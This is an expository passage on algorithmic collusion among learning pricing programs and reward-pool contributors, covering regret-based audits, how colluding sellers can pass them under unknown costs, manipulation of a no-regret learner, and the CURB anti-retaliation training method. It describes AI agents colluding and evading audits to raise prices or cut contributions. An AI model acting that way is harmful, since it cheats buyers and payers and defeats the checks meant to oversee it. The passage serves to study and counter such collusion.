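Ordinary regret, which compares a seller with the best single price over all rounds, is too weak a test for these markets. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which one seller manipulates a common type of no-regret learner into charging high prices, even though both sellers have vanishing ordinary regret. Even-Dar and colleagues proved that this cannot happen in a pool with a constant unit cost if every contributor has vanishing ordinary regret.

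Pools are also easier to audit than prices, because a payer who holds everyone's scores can calculate exactly what any other contribution would have earned, though not what it would have cost. An auditor of prices sees how much a seller sold at the price it charged and has to estimate what it would have sold at others. According to Hartline's review, halving the regret the auditor tolerates roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed.

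Unknown costs seriously weaken the audit because a seller passes if its behaviour would be competitive at any cost the auditor considers plausible. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two Q-learning programs without memory, whose high prices came from errors in their estimates. The programs usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. An auditor who tolerated regret of up to 0.006 would flag the seller if they knew its true cost, but pass it if they considered 0.30 plausible.

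In a pool, the payer can't tell restraint from a higher cost. Four contributors who each give 15 units behave like honest competitors with a unit cost of 1.25. If their true cost is 1 and the payer can't rule out 1.25, they can give only 60 units in total and still pass as honest. With the same information, the payer could set a cap just above 1.25 and bring in nearly 80 units.

The audit must also cover everyone. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied a market where buyers always purchase from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 1, and production costs nothing. One seller uses a no-regret learning program. The other draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, so it can't threaten the learner. Suppose this second seller draws prices between 0.37 and 1, distributed so that the learner expects to earn about 0.37 at any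 price in that range. A slight adjustment to the distribution then leads the learner to price near the top of the range. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, and both sellers profit.

A pool allows a similar trick. Suppose two contributors share 100 at a unit cost of 1, and one of them gives 50 units in half of the rounds, chosen at random, and nothing in the rest. The other, a no-regret learner, does best by giving a token amount, which wins the whole pool whenever its rival gives nothing. The payer receives about 25 units a round, instead of the 50 it would receive if both competed. The learner earns about 50 and passes the audit. Its rival fails, because it could have won nearly the whole pool by giving far less. The rival earns 25, the same as it would by competing, so its owner would probably do this only if it had a stake in the learner's profits.

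A pass describes only past behaviour. Hartline, Wang and Zhang proved that one record of a program's choices can't reliably reveal its average regret over all the ways it might have behaved.

### Training programs not to retaliate

In September 2026, Sivachandran and Paleja introduced CURB, a method that changes how programs learn so that they stop punishing one another. It lowers a program's reward by

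λ × (difference between its behaviour after a rival defects and after a rival cooperates)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The difference is the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that shifts from some actions to others. Suppose a program charges a high price 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% of the time after a defection, and a low price otherwise. The distance is 0.7. With λ = 0.5, the program loses 0.35 per round, on a scale where a cartel member's profit is 1.

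CURB counts a price as a defection if it is below the recent median. A program that ignores its rival is not penalized, but two such programs could still settle on the cartel price. Every 100 rounds, CURB therefore trains each program on five invented examples in which the program undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate.

Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB in Calvano and colleagues' market, with 20 runs for each setting. The profit gain fell from 88% without CURB to 0.3% with a penalty of λ = 0.2 and 0.2% with λ = 0.5. Setting λ to 0.05 made little difference. With three sellers, λ = 0.2 was only partly effective, but λ = 0.5 brought the gain close to zero. CURB also worked when the programs chose quantities instead of prices, which is closer to a reward pool, and when they used neural networks to estimate profits.

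The penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and the imaginary examples alone had almost no effect. This is some evidence that reactions to rivals help keep prices high in this market, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the apparent punishments there could not deter a well-planned deviation.

Sivachandran and Paleja also proved that, with two players and a strong enough penalty, no equilibrium that relies on punishment can be a resting point of the learning process. In the market they tested, their formula requires a λ of roughly 1 or more, at least twice the strongest penalty they used. The experiments therefore support the good results more than the proof does, and the proof doesn't cover larger groups.

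It is unclear whether CURB would detect collusion that doesn't depend on punishment. The programs that Frick trained by proximal policy optimisation charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so CURB's penalty would have been close to zero. The imaginary examples might correct such a program's mistakes, but a designer needs to know the profit formula to invent those examples.

CURB also has to run inside each contributor's own program, and it removes profits the contributor would otherwise earn. A company that divides a budget among its own AI agents could install it, but an open network such as Bittensor would have to persuade its contributors to use it and then check that they had.
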